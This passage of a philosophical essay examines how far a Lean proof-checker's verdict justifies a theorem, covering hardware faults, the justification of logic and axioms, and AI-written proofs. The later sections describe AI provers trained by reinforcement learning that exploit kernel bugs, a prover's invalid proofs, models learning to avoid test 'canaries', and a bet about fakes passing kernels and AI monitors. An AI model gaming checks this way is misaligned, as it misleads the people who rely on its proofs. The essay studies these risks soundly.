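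Other faults affect single chips. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, describes a processor with one bad core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, with no crash or warning. In the same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. The most precise rate, published by Shaobu Wang and colleagues in 2023, comes from tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba, of which 3.61 in every 10,000 caused silent errors.

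Memory fails more often. A 2009 study of Google's servers by Bianca Schroeder and colleagues found that about a third of the machines had at least one memory error a year. Servers normally use memory that corrects a single wrong bit, but many laptops don't.

One could also try to verify the processor. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person directed AI agents in building a small software system and a chip design in five weeks. Lean checked the step from the specification to some of the circuit descriptions. Other programs checked that later versions of the design matched earlier ones by searching for any input on which two circuits differed. In the design Hickey submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and AI agents had written the rest directly. The proofs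 in Hickey's method don't cover semiconductor physics, and a proof about a circuit design can't rule out a speck of dust on the actual chip.

### What rerunning the check achieves

If the number theorist's proof is valid, a hardware error can only make the checker reject it or crash. A hardware error is harmful only if it makes the checker accept an *invalid* proof. This is much less likely, because nearly every disturbance causes a mismatch between two things that should match.

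A rough calculation shows how hard it is for a single random error. The official kernel executes about 12 trillion instructions to check Mathlib. Assume that an equally long proof contains one invalid step, that the kernel spends a million instructions on the checks that should reject it, and that one error hits an instruction at random. The chance that it hits one of those million is

1,000,000 / 12,000,000,000,000 = 1/12,000,000,

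and it would still have to turn "no" into "yes".

A defective core is more worrying, because it can make the same mistake repeatedly. Take the worst case, in which every defective processor accepts the invalid proof, and use Alibaba's rate. With processors chosen independently, the probability that all of them are defective is:

| Processors | Probability that all are defective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,770 |
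| 2 | 1 in 7.7 million |
| 3 | 1 in 21 billion |

Running the check again on the same core may add nothing, since the core can fail in the same way. These figures also leave out errors that several processors share. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance (an invented number) that a design fault like the Pentium's makes every processor of a certain model accept the proof. Then the chance that two runs on that model both fail is about 1.1 in a million, and a third run barely reduces it. Using a different design, such as an ARM processor after an Intel one, helps far more. None of this protects against a bug in the checker, since both processors would run the buggy code correctly.

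People can also compare the compiled files as well as the final verdict. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same file. Two damaged runs could easily both end in the single word "accepted", but they would rarely produce identical large files. A match is therefore strong evidence that random errors didn't affect the compilation, though it doesn't cover the later run of the checker.

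### Whether trusting the run is an empirical premise

Suppose the number theorist has done everything she can by reasoning. She has worked through a proof that con-leche is correct, and she accepts the set theory it assumes. Her argument for the theorem is then:

1. If con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
2. con-leche accepts this proof of this statement.
3. So the statement is true.

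The second line is a mathematical claim about what a fixed procedure gives for a fixed text. Someone with enough time and paper could work it out by hand and know it a priori, but she believes it because a computer printed "accepted". To get from the printout to the second line, she needs the further claim that this machine, on this run, did what the program specifies. That claim concerns an event at a particular place and time and, as Fetzer argued, a theorem about the program cannot establish what happened in the machine.

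Burge answered worries about physical processes by saying that a person may rely on her brain and memory without a premise about them. Someone who carried out the check by hand would depend on her brain physically, but she would need no premise about it. Asked why con-leche accepts the proof, she could go through the steps again, and those steps would be her reasons. The number theorist has no steps to go through, so she would have to mention the printout, the computer it came from and the second run that agreed with it. By Burge's test, the claim about the run is therefore an empirical premise.

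Careful people recheck their hand calculations without making "I calculated correctly" one of their reasons for the result, because repeating a calculation means going through those reasons again. Rerunning a checker gives them a second report instead, and how strongly that report supports the result depends on facts such as how often processors fail and whether the two machines share a design.

She started with a much broader premise, that thousands of lines of kernel code contained no mistake that could make the kernel wrongly accept this proof, and her evidence was a record that included several soundness bugs in a single summer. Now she only has to believe that a computer executed a known program correctly. Engineers have measured how often that goes wrong, and she can make an error less likely by rerunning the program on a different computer.

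## What justifies the rules and axioms themselves

The number theorist's argument began with the claim that if con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true. The proof of that claim uses logic and assumes a set theory, so she still needs a reason to believe both. A kernel can't provide one, because it applies modus ponens whenever a proof calls for it and would apply a bad rule in the same way if it were programmed to.

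### What the Tortoise refused to do

Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford under his real name, Charles Dodgson, wrote a short dialogue about what happens when someone asks for a reason to apply a rule. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss a piece of an argument from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
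- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The conversation goes like this:

1. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. He says he does not yet accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.
2. Achilles asks him to accept C. The Tortoise agrees, as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook.
3. Achilles says that Z now follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" statement, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He accepts D too, once it is in the notebook.
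4. Achilles says that logic now leaves him no choice. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as well, and it becomes E.

Months later in Carroll's dialogue, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts 1,001 steps so far, with several million to come. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, write that the piece drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime but that philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

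C, D and E are all true, but the Tortoise only adds statements to a list and never draws a conclusion from them. Modus ponens is a step a reasoner has to take, and adding another premise cannot replace it.

A kernel makes the difference visible, because its premises are data and its rules are code. Lean can prove modus ponens as a theorem, as in the small example for Comparator:

mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q

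Suppose someone deletes the application rule from the kernel and offers the theorem mp as a replacement. To conclude B from a : A and f : A → B, she writes mp A B a f. This expression applies mp to A, the result to B, the next result to a and the last one to f, and each of these four steps needs the deleted rule. A second theorem about how to use mp would not help, because she would have to apply that one too.

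Designers can represent some rules as data instead of code. Isabelle, for instance, lets users state the rules of many logics in one basic logic. But its kernel can use those statements only by applying the rules of the basic logic, which are written in code.

### Where a chain of reasons can end

If someone asks the number theorist why she trusts modus ponens, any answer she gives is another claim, and she needs an inference to get from it to her conclusion. If the questions continue, her reasons must go on forever, repeat, or stop at something for which she has no further reason. Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* traces the argument that reasons must stop at basic beliefs back to Aristotle.

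An endless series of justifications looks hopeless for logic, since anyone who needed one would be like Achilles in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", who has to keep adding premises and never reaches his conclusion. So philosophers who think people are justified in using basic logic either defend some kind of circular justification or explain why it is legitimate to stop giving justifications at some point.

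### Circular justification and "tonk"

Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, uses the following argument for modus ponens as his example. Suppose p and "if p, then q" are both true. By the truth table for "if", whenever both are true, q is true. So q is true.

The last step itself uses modus ponens but, unlike in an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion is not one of the premises. Boghossian calls such an argument rule-circular. Michael Dummett had granted in 1991 that it would not persuade anyone who doubted the rule, but he thought it could satisfy a philosopher who accepts the rule and wants to understand what entitles people to use it.

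But if rule-circular arguments are acceptable, they may justify terrible rules as well. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

The first rule resembles a rule for "or", and the second resembles a rule for "and". Together they let us prove any statement. From 2 + 2 = 4, the first rule gives "2 + 2 = 4 tonk 0 = 1", and the second rule then gives 0 = 1.

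Boghossian reports an example of Crispin Wright's in which a person who already reasons with tonk defends its first rule:

1. "P tonk Q" is true exactly when "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. (This is meant to give the meaning of "tonk".)
2. Suppose P.
3. Then "P" is true.
4. So "P" is true tonk "Q" is true. (This uses tonk's first rule.)
5. So "P tonk Q" is true, by lines 1 and 4.
6. So P tonk Q.
7. Therefore, if P, then P tonk Q.

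If we replace "tonk" with "or" throughout, we get a respectable argument for a rule about "or". We therefore can't distinguish good rules from bad ones by the form of the argument.

Boghossian answers that a rule-circular argument justifies a rule only if the rule helps to give a word its meaning. Tonk's rules fail this test because no truth table satisfies both of them. When A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so "tonk" has no meaning. Modus ponens, however, plausibly helps to fix what "if" means. Someone with no disposition to reason that way could not have the thought that needs justifying. Boghossian concludes that people are entitled to use the rule before they have any argument for it, and that they can then use it in an argument that it is valid.

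Nuel Belnap proposed a different test in 1962. As *Inferentialism, Structure and Conservativeness* explains, he required that new logical vocabulary not make anything new derivable in the old vocabulary. Tonk fails because it makes 0 = 1 derivable. Lean has a related safeguard for inductive types, because the kernel, not the user, generates the rule for taking an element apart. If "A tonk B" can be built only from a proof of A, the kernel's rule gives back a proof of A, not one of B.

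Boghossian later found that his test was too permissive. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, he invents the word "flurg" and gives it two rules: every elliptic curve is flurg, and everything flurg corresponds to a modular form. These rules never lead from a truth to a falsehood, because the modularity theorem guarantees that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form. Yet nobody can come to know that theorem by making up a word. Boghossian concludes that a good concept leaves open whether anything fits it. A physicist's concept of a neutrino, for example, commits her only to the claim that *if* anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. The concept "if" can't be made conditional in this way, because the conditional version would already use "if", and this may be why modus ponens is an exception to the requirement.

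A real logician, Vann McGee, poses a harder problem. In 1985 he argued that modus ponens fails for some conditionals that contain other conditionals. In his example, before the 1980 American election, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead, the Democrat Jimmy Carter second, and another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But it was not reasonable to believe the conclusion that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter would win instead. Williamson pointed out that McGee plainly understands the word "if", whether or not he is right. Understanding it therefore can't require accepting modus ponens in every case.

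This is a serious objection to an account of the English word "if". It matters less for Lean, whose arrow is not meant to capture every use of that word. In Lean, a proof of A → B is a function, so someone who did not apply it to a proof of A would not be using Lean's arrow.

### A right to stop

Other philosophers think the chain of reasons can stop at basic rules. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright (2014) defends an entitlement that does not rest on evidence. He begins with Wittgenstein's remark that a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Roughly, a person may trust something her inquiry presupposes if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would need presuppositions that are no more secure. Unlike Burge's entitlement, Wright's does not require that the thing trusted be reliable.

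Pedersen's *Entitlement, value and rationality* discusses the worry about whether this is a reason to *believe* anything. Perhaps this shows only that carrying on is sensible, as it may be sensible to bet on the only horse left in the race.

In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter try to explain which methods people may rely on without further support, and why. They start from projects that a rational person ought to pursue, such as understanding the world and planning for the future. A thinker may use a basic method if she can succeed in such a project by using it, and can't succeed if the method doesn't work. Modus ponens meets this condition because planning requires it. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains, and then sees rain, has to combine the plan with what she sees to conclude that she should take the umbrella. No such project needs the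 fallacy of inferring "p" from "if p, then q" and "q", so it doesn't meet the condition.

Enoch and Schechter borrow a story from Hans Reichenbach about a blind man lost in the mountains. He feels his way along a trail with his stick, not knowing whether it leads to safety or over a cliff, because if there is a way out, this is how he will find it. Following the trail is reasonable, but he has no reason to believe that he will survive. The obvious objection to their account of logic is that it, too, shows that an action is reasonable without justifying a belief. They reply that survival is not a rationally required project, and that the blind man could follow the trail without believing that it leads to safety. They also stress that their account explains why a thinker is justified, so the thinker need not know the explanation.

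That reply seems fair for modus ponens, which is hard to think without. But the account covers very little of what Lean's kernel does. People can plan for rain without universe levels or quotient types, and probably without the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Even where a project requires some rule, it may not settle which one. Enoch and Schechter consider this problem for inference to the best explanation, where many slightly different standards of "best" might serve equally well. Similarly, a planner could get by with a version of modus ponens that makes exceptions for McGee's cases.

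### Convention, experience and mutual adjustment

In "Truth by Convention" (1936), W. V. Quine argued against the idea that modus ponens holds because people decided to use "if" in a way that makes it hold. There are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions have to be general. In Boghossian's version, one convention covers every case of modus ponens: whenever two statements are related to a third as "p" and "if p, then q" are to "q", they imply it. To learn from this that "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" imply "the street is wet", someone has to apply the convention to these three sentences and then use modus ponens. So logic can't come from the conventions, because deriving anything from them already requires logic.

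Quine later offered a replacement. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he described a person's beliefs as a web that faces experience only as a whole. When a prediction fails, something in the web has to change, and it could be a law of logic. He mentioned a proposal to give up excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics. Hilary Putnam later proposed giving up a distributive law, which leads from "p and (q or r)" to "(p and q) or (p and r)". If Quine was right, logic gets its support from the success of science, so every proof, including the four-page pencil proof, rests on experience.

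Boghossian objects that Quine's method needs the logic it is supposed to support. To choose between two combinations of a theory and a logic, a scientist has to reason that the best combination is the one that predicts these observations, that this one predicts them, and that this one is therefore best. If circularity rules out a non-empirical justification of modus ponens, it also rules out Quine's empirical one. Boghossian allows that experience might coherently decide a dispute over a less basic law, such as Putnam's.

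Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, distinguish two kinds of a priori justification that Quine rejected together. Weak a priori justification uses no evidence from the senses, and the strong kind also can't be defeated by purely empirical considerations. If a follower of Quine shows that physics could one day overturn a law of logic, this rules out only the strong kind, which pencil-and-paper proofs have never had.

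Nelson Goodman's 1955 account is also circular, but it doesn't make logic depend on physics. He held that people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other. They drop a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls later named the result reflective equilibrium. Goodman's account fits well with what happened after Russell's paradox, when mathematicians gave up the principle that every property defines a set and kept most of the mathematics they had built with sets.

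Reflective equilibrium is less convincing as a justification. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that a person's bad reasoning habits can also be in equilibrium. A gambler may believe that red is due after a run of black, endorse the general rule, and feel no tension. Boghossian raises a more basic objection in *Blind Reasoning*. Someone must already have standards of consistency and consequence to tell whether beliefs conflict, so coherence can't justify logic in the first place.

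### The adoption problem

In 1974 Saul Kripke used Carroll's point against Quine and Putnam. He imagined a man who doesn't see that a universal statement implies its instances, so the man accepts that all ravens are black but can't conclude that a particular raven is black. Suppose Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the man believes it. This new belief is itself a universal statement, so he can't apply it to the statement about ravens.

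Padró, in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, defines adopting a principle as first accepting it and then, because of that acceptance, beginning to infer in accordance with it. She argues that nobody can adopt certain basic principles in this sense. A person can't take up modus ponens as a hypothesis and see how it works out, although Quine made changing one's logic sound like changing one's theory of the planets.

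Boghossian and Wright think this argument depends on an assumption that one can resist, namely that following a rule means drawing an inference from a statement of the rule. Some rules do work this way. A chess player who wants to castle checks that neither the king nor the rook has moved, that the squares between them are empty, and so on, and concludes that castling is allowed. If *every* rule worked like this, following modus ponens would require a prior use of modus ponens. But perhaps a rule can guide someone without such an inference. Boghossian and Wright still argue, on different grounds, that people can't freely adopt a significant class of basic principles.

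They also point out that a community could be caused to reason in a new way without considering any principle. A kernel gets its rules this way. The programmer who restores the application rule changes what the kernel does without persuading it of anything.

The adoption problem concerns how people come to use a rule, not what justifies it. A follower of Quine can agree that nobody ever chose modus ponens and still hold that centuries of successful science support it. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue along these lines that people who already have basic reasoning skills can rationally revise their logic, and that Quine's philosophy does not require those skills to be adoptable.

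Each of these accounts has difficulties, but only Quine's makes experience part of the reason for trusting modus ponens. The strongest objection to each applies to everyone who reasons, whatever tools they use.

### Axioms

A person can reject an axiom and still reason normally, but she can't easily reject modus ponens, so axioms need more support than basic rules do. Kurt Gödel described two kinds of support. In 1964 he wrote that some axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". He also thought that an axiom's consequences could justify accepting it, especially consequences that people can prove without it but with much more work. Penelope Maddy's "Believing the Axioms" (1988) calls these intrinsic and extrinsic support.

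Intrinsic support has a mixed record. Euclid's parallel postulate seemed self-evident for two thousand years, and the principle about sets that led to Russell's paradox also seemed self-evident. Boghossian complains that nobody has found a way to distinguish what is self-evident from what has only seemed so for a long time. Extrinsic support is also limited, because the consequences people can check independently are the ones for which they didn't strictly need the axiom, and those that do need it are the hardest to check.

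The axiom of choice has both kinds of support. Bertrand Russell explained it with infinitely many pairs of boots and of socks. We can select one boot from each pair by always taking the left one. The socks in a pair are alike, so there is no such rule for them, but under the axiom a selection still exists. Many people find this obvious. In 1904 Ernst Zermelo used the axiom to prove that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every nonempty part has a first element. Émile Borel, Henri Lebesgue and other analysts objected that he had not said how to make the choices. Zermelo replied in 1908 that important theorems needed the axiom, and that mathematicians had long used it without noticing, which suggested that it was self-evident.

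The axiom of choice has a consequence that is hard to believe. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together, without stretching, into two balls of the original size. This is not a contradiction, because the pieces are too scattered to have a defined volume. But anyone who accepts the axiom because it feels obvious has to explain why that feeling should count for more than the feeling that one ball can't become two. Most mathematicians accept the axiom because it is useful.

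A number theorist can often avoid deciding whether to accept the axiom of choice. Gödel showed in 1938 that any universe of sets satisfying the other standard axioms contains a smaller one, built in stages, in which choice holds. Both have the same natural numbers, so in standard set theory, any statement about natural numbers that has a proof with choice also has a proof without it. We can't simply drop Lean's choice axiom, because Lean's library uses it, together with the other two axioms, to derive excluded middle. But if we translate a Lean theorem into set theory, where excluded middle is already part of the logic, we can apply Gödel's result there.

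Lean's universe levels are as strong as a series of inaccessible cardinals, which are harder to defend. Maddy discusses one intrinsic argument for them under the name "uniformity". The set of all subsets of a finite set is finite, and so is the union of finitely many finite sets. These operations never produce an infinite set from finite ones, yet set theory has an axiom that infinite sets exist. The same operations can't reach an inaccessible cardinal from below. If one size of set is unreachable in this way, it would seem arbitrary for no larger size to be. The argument is suggestive, but the universe of sets may be arbitrary in this respect.

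The extrinsic support for inaccessible cardinals is modest. The existence of one implies that standard set theory is consistent, which is a new theorem about natural numbers, but nobody can verify it independently. Much of the confidence in these cardinals comes from use. Alexander Grothendieck and his students built large parts of algebraic geometry with universes, which amount to the same assumption, and nobody has found a contradiction in the sixty years since.

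That last reason is a track record, so by Burge's test it is an empirical premise. The other kinds of support are not empirical. The argument from uniformity does not appeal to experience, and someone who derives a consequence from an axiom and then proves it again without the axiom has mathematical, though inconclusive, evidence for the axiom. Gödel compared the way such axioms are supported to the way well-established physical theories are, but the evidence for the axioms need not come from the senses.

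### From "provable" to "true"

The kernel's acceptance of a proof gives the number theorist her theorem only by way of the axioms and rules. Suppose she has dealt with the kernel and the machine. Her reasoning is then:

1. The kernel accepted a proof of S.
2. So there is a derivation of S from the axioms by the rules.
3. Whatever has such a derivation is true.
4. So S is true.

Line 3 is the claim that the system is sound. Running the kernel doesn't support this claim, because a flawless checker for Frege's inconsistent logic would have established the first two lines for any statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system also can't prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent.

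Duede and Davey use this step when they argue that a transparent checker gives people a priori knowledge. They say that once the checker reports no errors, we know that there is a correct proof of X, and "because there is a correct proof of X, X is true". "Correct" could mean that each line follows by a permitted rule. The checker can establish this, but the truth of X does not follow from it without line 3. "Correct" could also mean that the proof shows X to be true, in which case X follows, but the checker has not established that the proof is correct in this sense. Duede and Davey bring in line 3 when they suppose that the checker looks for "genuine axioms" and standard rules. Their conclusion can still hold, provided that people's knowledge of the axioms and rules is itself a priori.

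How much of line 3 she needs depends on S. Suppose S is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation could confirm this by trying every pair of smaller primes. Any system with basic arithmetic can carry out that calculation, so a system that proved the conjecture when it was false could also prove that the counterexample exists, and would be inconsistent. For a statement of this kind, it is therefore enough that the system is consistent.

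The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form of the same kind. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that it holds exactly when, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, and the right side is about 12.83. If the inequality failed for some n, calculating both sides precisely enough would reveal it. A number theorist who accepts Lagarias's proof therefore doesn't have to believe that inaccessible cardinals exist, or even that the axiom of choice is true. She needs only the weaker claim that Lean's theory contains no contradiction.

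The earlier example of a consistent theory with a false theorem, standard set theory plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", does not conflict with this. Its false theorem is that a proof of a contradiction in ZFC *exists*. No finite calculation can refute that claim, because there are always more proofs to check.

### The same debt on paper

Someone who works through a pencil proof seems not to need line 3, the claim that everything derivable is true. She believes the axioms, follows each step and arrives at S. The number theorist can't follow the steps, so she needs the general claim, but accepting it requires very little beyond what the reader of the pencil proof already accepts. If the axioms are true and each rule leads only from truths to truths, then every line of every derivation is true. This argument uses induction over derivations and a notion of truth that the system can't fully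 define, so the number theorist does assume slightly more. Still, it would be strange to trust the axioms and rules throughout a long pencil proof and then refuse to believe that they are sound.

Most mathematicians use published theorems whose proofs they have not followed. If they accept a referee's word that a proof is correct, they infer from the existence of a proof that the theorem is true, as someone relying on a proof checker does. Both inferences require the same axioms to be true and the same rules to preserve truth.

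The choice of proof checker can change how much its users assume. HOL Light's logic is weaker than standard set theory, while Lean's is stronger than most papers in number theory need. Lean's axiom report would not reveal this, since it lists the axiom of choice but not inaccessible cardinals, whose strength comes from the universe levels in Lean's rules. Mathematicians working on paper also choose how much to assume, and those who use Grothendieck universes assume inaccessible cardinals.

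If someone derived a contradiction from these cardinals, Lean's rules would allow a proof of False, and the theorem about con-leche would depend on a false assumption. Paper proofs that use universes would have the same problem. Mathematicians would have to check both kinds of proof to find out which results survive with weaker assumptions, as they did with set theory after Russell's paradox. They could at least use a program to find every step in the formal proofs that uses a higher universe level, whereas people writing proofs on paper often don't state which assumptions they are using.

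## Whether an AI author weakens the justification

Under the de Bruijn criterion, the number theorist should ignore how somebody found a proof and look only at the check. That is good advice if the checker never accepts an invalid proof. If it occasionally does, the author matters, because authors differ in how many invalid proofs they submit and in how likely those proofs are to trigger a bug in the checker.

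### Searching for whatever passes

Companies train many AI provers by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many proofs, a program checks each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, the pseudonymous Lean user GasStationManager (2025) warns that a perfect checker rewards only valid proofs, but if the checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and training will then reinforce exploiting it.

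Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million, and a prover submits 100,000 invalid proofs, each with an independent chance of getting through. (The rate is invented.) The probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Provers do work on this scale. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 8,192 attempts per problem and for Delta-Prover with 16,384. At 8,192 attempts per problem, a prover that can't solve a dozen problems produces nearly 100,000 invalid proofs.

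The number theorist hears only about the attempt that passed. Say all 100,000 attempts were at one conjecture, and she thought it equally likely beforehand that the model would find a real proof or that it would produce only invalid ones. After an acceptance, the probability that the proof is invalid is

(0.5 × 0.095) / (0.5 × 0.095 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 8.7%.

If a mathematician had submitted a single proof that was equally likely to be valid or invalid, the same calculation would give about one in a million. The same checker gives the same verdict in both cases, but the long search makes that verdict much weaker evidence. The problem is worst for hard conjectures. A prover that can find a valid proof will usually do so long before it hits a rare bug, but if it cannot prove the conjecture, only an invalid proof can pass.

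Treating the attempts as independent understates the chance that a fake proof will pass, because a prover can learn from its failures. A fake might pass only if the prover gets 20 yes-or-no choices right. A random guess would succeed about once in a million tries, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. But if each rejection reveals the first wrong choice, the prover can correct one choice at a time and will succeed by the 21st attempt. Real error messages are rarely that helpful, but they carry some information, and a model that has found a trick in training can use it on other problems.

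Something like this has happened with the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a faulty search command in three invalid proofs, one for a problem from the miniF2F benchmark and two for problems from PutnamBench. GasStationManager found that the step skipped in the miniF2F proof was the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is true. In the same thread, Jason Rute suggested that the model may have treated the faulty line as a legitimate step. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI systems "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal", but selection requires only that the faulty line earn a reward, not that the model intend to cheat.

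### Why a good record with human proofs does not carry over

A checker's false-acceptance rate is the share of invalid proofs from a particular source that happen to hit a bug, so it can vary between sources. People who write Lean by hand forget cases and misapply lemmas. If a kernel has caught every such mistake for years, we can infer that mistakes of that sort rarely hit its bugs. We can infer much less about proofs produced by a search that continues until something passes.

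The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* advises readers to treat AI-written proofs and programs as the work of an AI that tends to exploit its reward. It also notes that developers of the proof assistant Agda had 9 open and 74 closed reports labelled "false", the label they use for proofs of False. One commenter replied that the weaknesses of proof assistants are fixable. He writes his main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are his own and "hopefully random".

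Isolation reduces how many bugs a search can reach. When the proof arrives as plain text, its author can exploit only bugs in how the checker handles that text. That rules out the first of the July bugs, for instance, but not the Collatz bug.

A second kernel also helps against a risk that the earlier arithmetic left out, which is that training pushes a model towards the bugs of the checker that supplies its reward. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), for example, describes a prover that gets its reward from Kimina Lean Server, which compiles its attempts in Lean. Such a model may pick up that server's weaknesses, but nothing in its training pushes it towards nanoda's. A fake proof that passes the first check will therefore get past nanoda only by luck or because the two checkers share a bug. A second kernel does not protect against an author who knows the bugs of both,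 as in the Collatz case.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest possible checks in training. This would stop models from learning easy exploits, but it would also train them against the best checker available. Developers who follow the advice should therefore keep at least one kernel out of training for the final check.

GasStationManager noticed a similar problem with "canaries", which are false statements mixed in with the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of a canary, the developers know that the checker has a bug. But if they discard every model that a canary exposes, they may end up with a model that has learned to avoid canaries. In May 2025, before people had found the bugs of 2026, Rute was more optimistic. He thought that a small, heavily inspected checker would leave little to attack, so such trouble would mostly require a true kernel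 bug.

### A bet on whether people would notice

In September 2026, Max and Thomas made a bet about how quickly people would spot a fake proof that had passed Comparator. Max wins if, within a year, experienced Lean programmers discuss such a proof and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. Both agree that a win for Max would mean a model was seriously misaligned and Lean urgently needed hardening.

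Max thinks a model trained until it gets past both Lean's kernel and a company's AI monitors could probably fool many people too. His experience in computer security has made him wary of assuming that any layer is safe. One of his examples is Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. If checking a proof could trigger this attack, hardware errors would no longer be random, and the earlier estimate of how rarely they matter would not apply.

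Thomas thinks cheating is hard to hide, because disguising an exploit in Lean source code means combining several unusual commands, and disguising those commands requires more unusual commands. People can also automate one of the tests that exposed the Collatz proof by writing every definition back out as ordinary source code and looking at the ones Lean rejects.

AI reviewers may help, but they sometimes accept faulty proofs and reject correct ones. In May 2025 GasStationManager gave the faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both models identified the bad line, but they also rejected another of the same prover's proofs, which had passed the checks.

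The terms of the bet favour Thomas, because Max can win only if somebody eventually finds the flaw. A fake that nobody detects during the year counts for Thomas, and so does one that experts never discuss. If Thomas wins, the number theorist will have some evidence that when people find flaws in prominent proofs, they find them quickly, but she will have learned little about the flaws they miss.

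### Whether known bugs remove the right to rely on a kernel

On Burge's account, a person may rely on a source without evidence only while she has no particular reason to doubt it. So even someone who has the right to rely on a kernel in this way might lose that right when she learns about the bugs and that the author is an AI.

There is a good case that she does. Philosophers distinguish sceptical doubts, such as the possibility that I am dreaming, which apply to nearly everything, from targeted doubts, which have specific grounds. The doubt about the kernel is targeted because the kernel had several soundness bugs in a single summer, AI systems found some of them, and an AI system that was optimizing for acceptance wrote this proof. To answer it, she would cite the fixes in her version, the agreement of a second kernel, or how the developers trained the model, all of which she knows from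 experience. In Malmgren's example of the professor who warns that a colleague is unreliable, the evidence that discredits the warning becomes part of the grounds for belief. By the same reasoning, her evidence becomes an empirical premise.

On the other side, knowing that a source is fallible doesn't usually remove the right to use it. People may still rely on their memories, even though psychologists have documented many errors of memory. Similarly, a repaired bug is a reason to install the new version rather than distrust it. Information that removes a doubt also need not become a reason for the belief. The mathematician in the earlier example learns that her medication causes slips in reasoning. If her pharmacist then tells her that she had been taking a placebo, her reason for believing the theorem is still her proof, not the pharmacist's word.

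The placebo example is a strong argument, but it doesn't apply to the kernel's user. The mathematician could do without the pharmacist by waiting until the drug would have worn off and going through her proof again. The kernel's user has no steps to recheck. Without the release notes and the second kernel, she has only the verdict she had reason to doubt. She needs the evidence that restores her confidence, so by Burge's test it is an empirical premise.

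Bugs in a proof checker's kernel are hardly a reason to doubt proofs that people write by hand, because the bugs are rare and an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit one. They are a more serious concern when a model searches for a proof that the kernel will accept, and how serious depends on the search. There is little reason to worry if the model succeeds on its third attempt and experts already expected the theorem to be true, but a surprising result after a million attempts deserves much more suspicion.

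Someone who has worked through the correctness proof of con-leche has answered the doubt about the program by reasoning, because the theorem covers every proof the checker might receive, including those designed to make it accept a false result. They still need evidence that the computer ran the program correctly. The number theorist has not done this work, and she was already relying on the kernel's record before she asked who wrote the proof. She needs more evidence when the author is an AI, but it is the same kind of evidence.

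### Whether the justification is mathematical at all

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, object to AI-written proofs on different grounds. They think mathematics demands a special kind of justification, which reliability alone can't provide. For example, an expert's word can give someone excellent reason to believe a theorem without giving her mathematical justification. They are mainly concerned with language models that write proofs in ordinary prose.

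Tanswell and Berg begin with a puzzle that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which agrees with addition on all the sums anyone has done so far but differs on some larger ones, so nobody's past answers show whether they were adding or "quadding". Tanswell and Berg point out that a language model learns from finitely many examples, and many different patterns fit any finite set. A model might have picked up a version of addition in which 2 + 2 = 4 except on line 1389 of a proof, where it equals 5, and testing can't rule out every such pattern.

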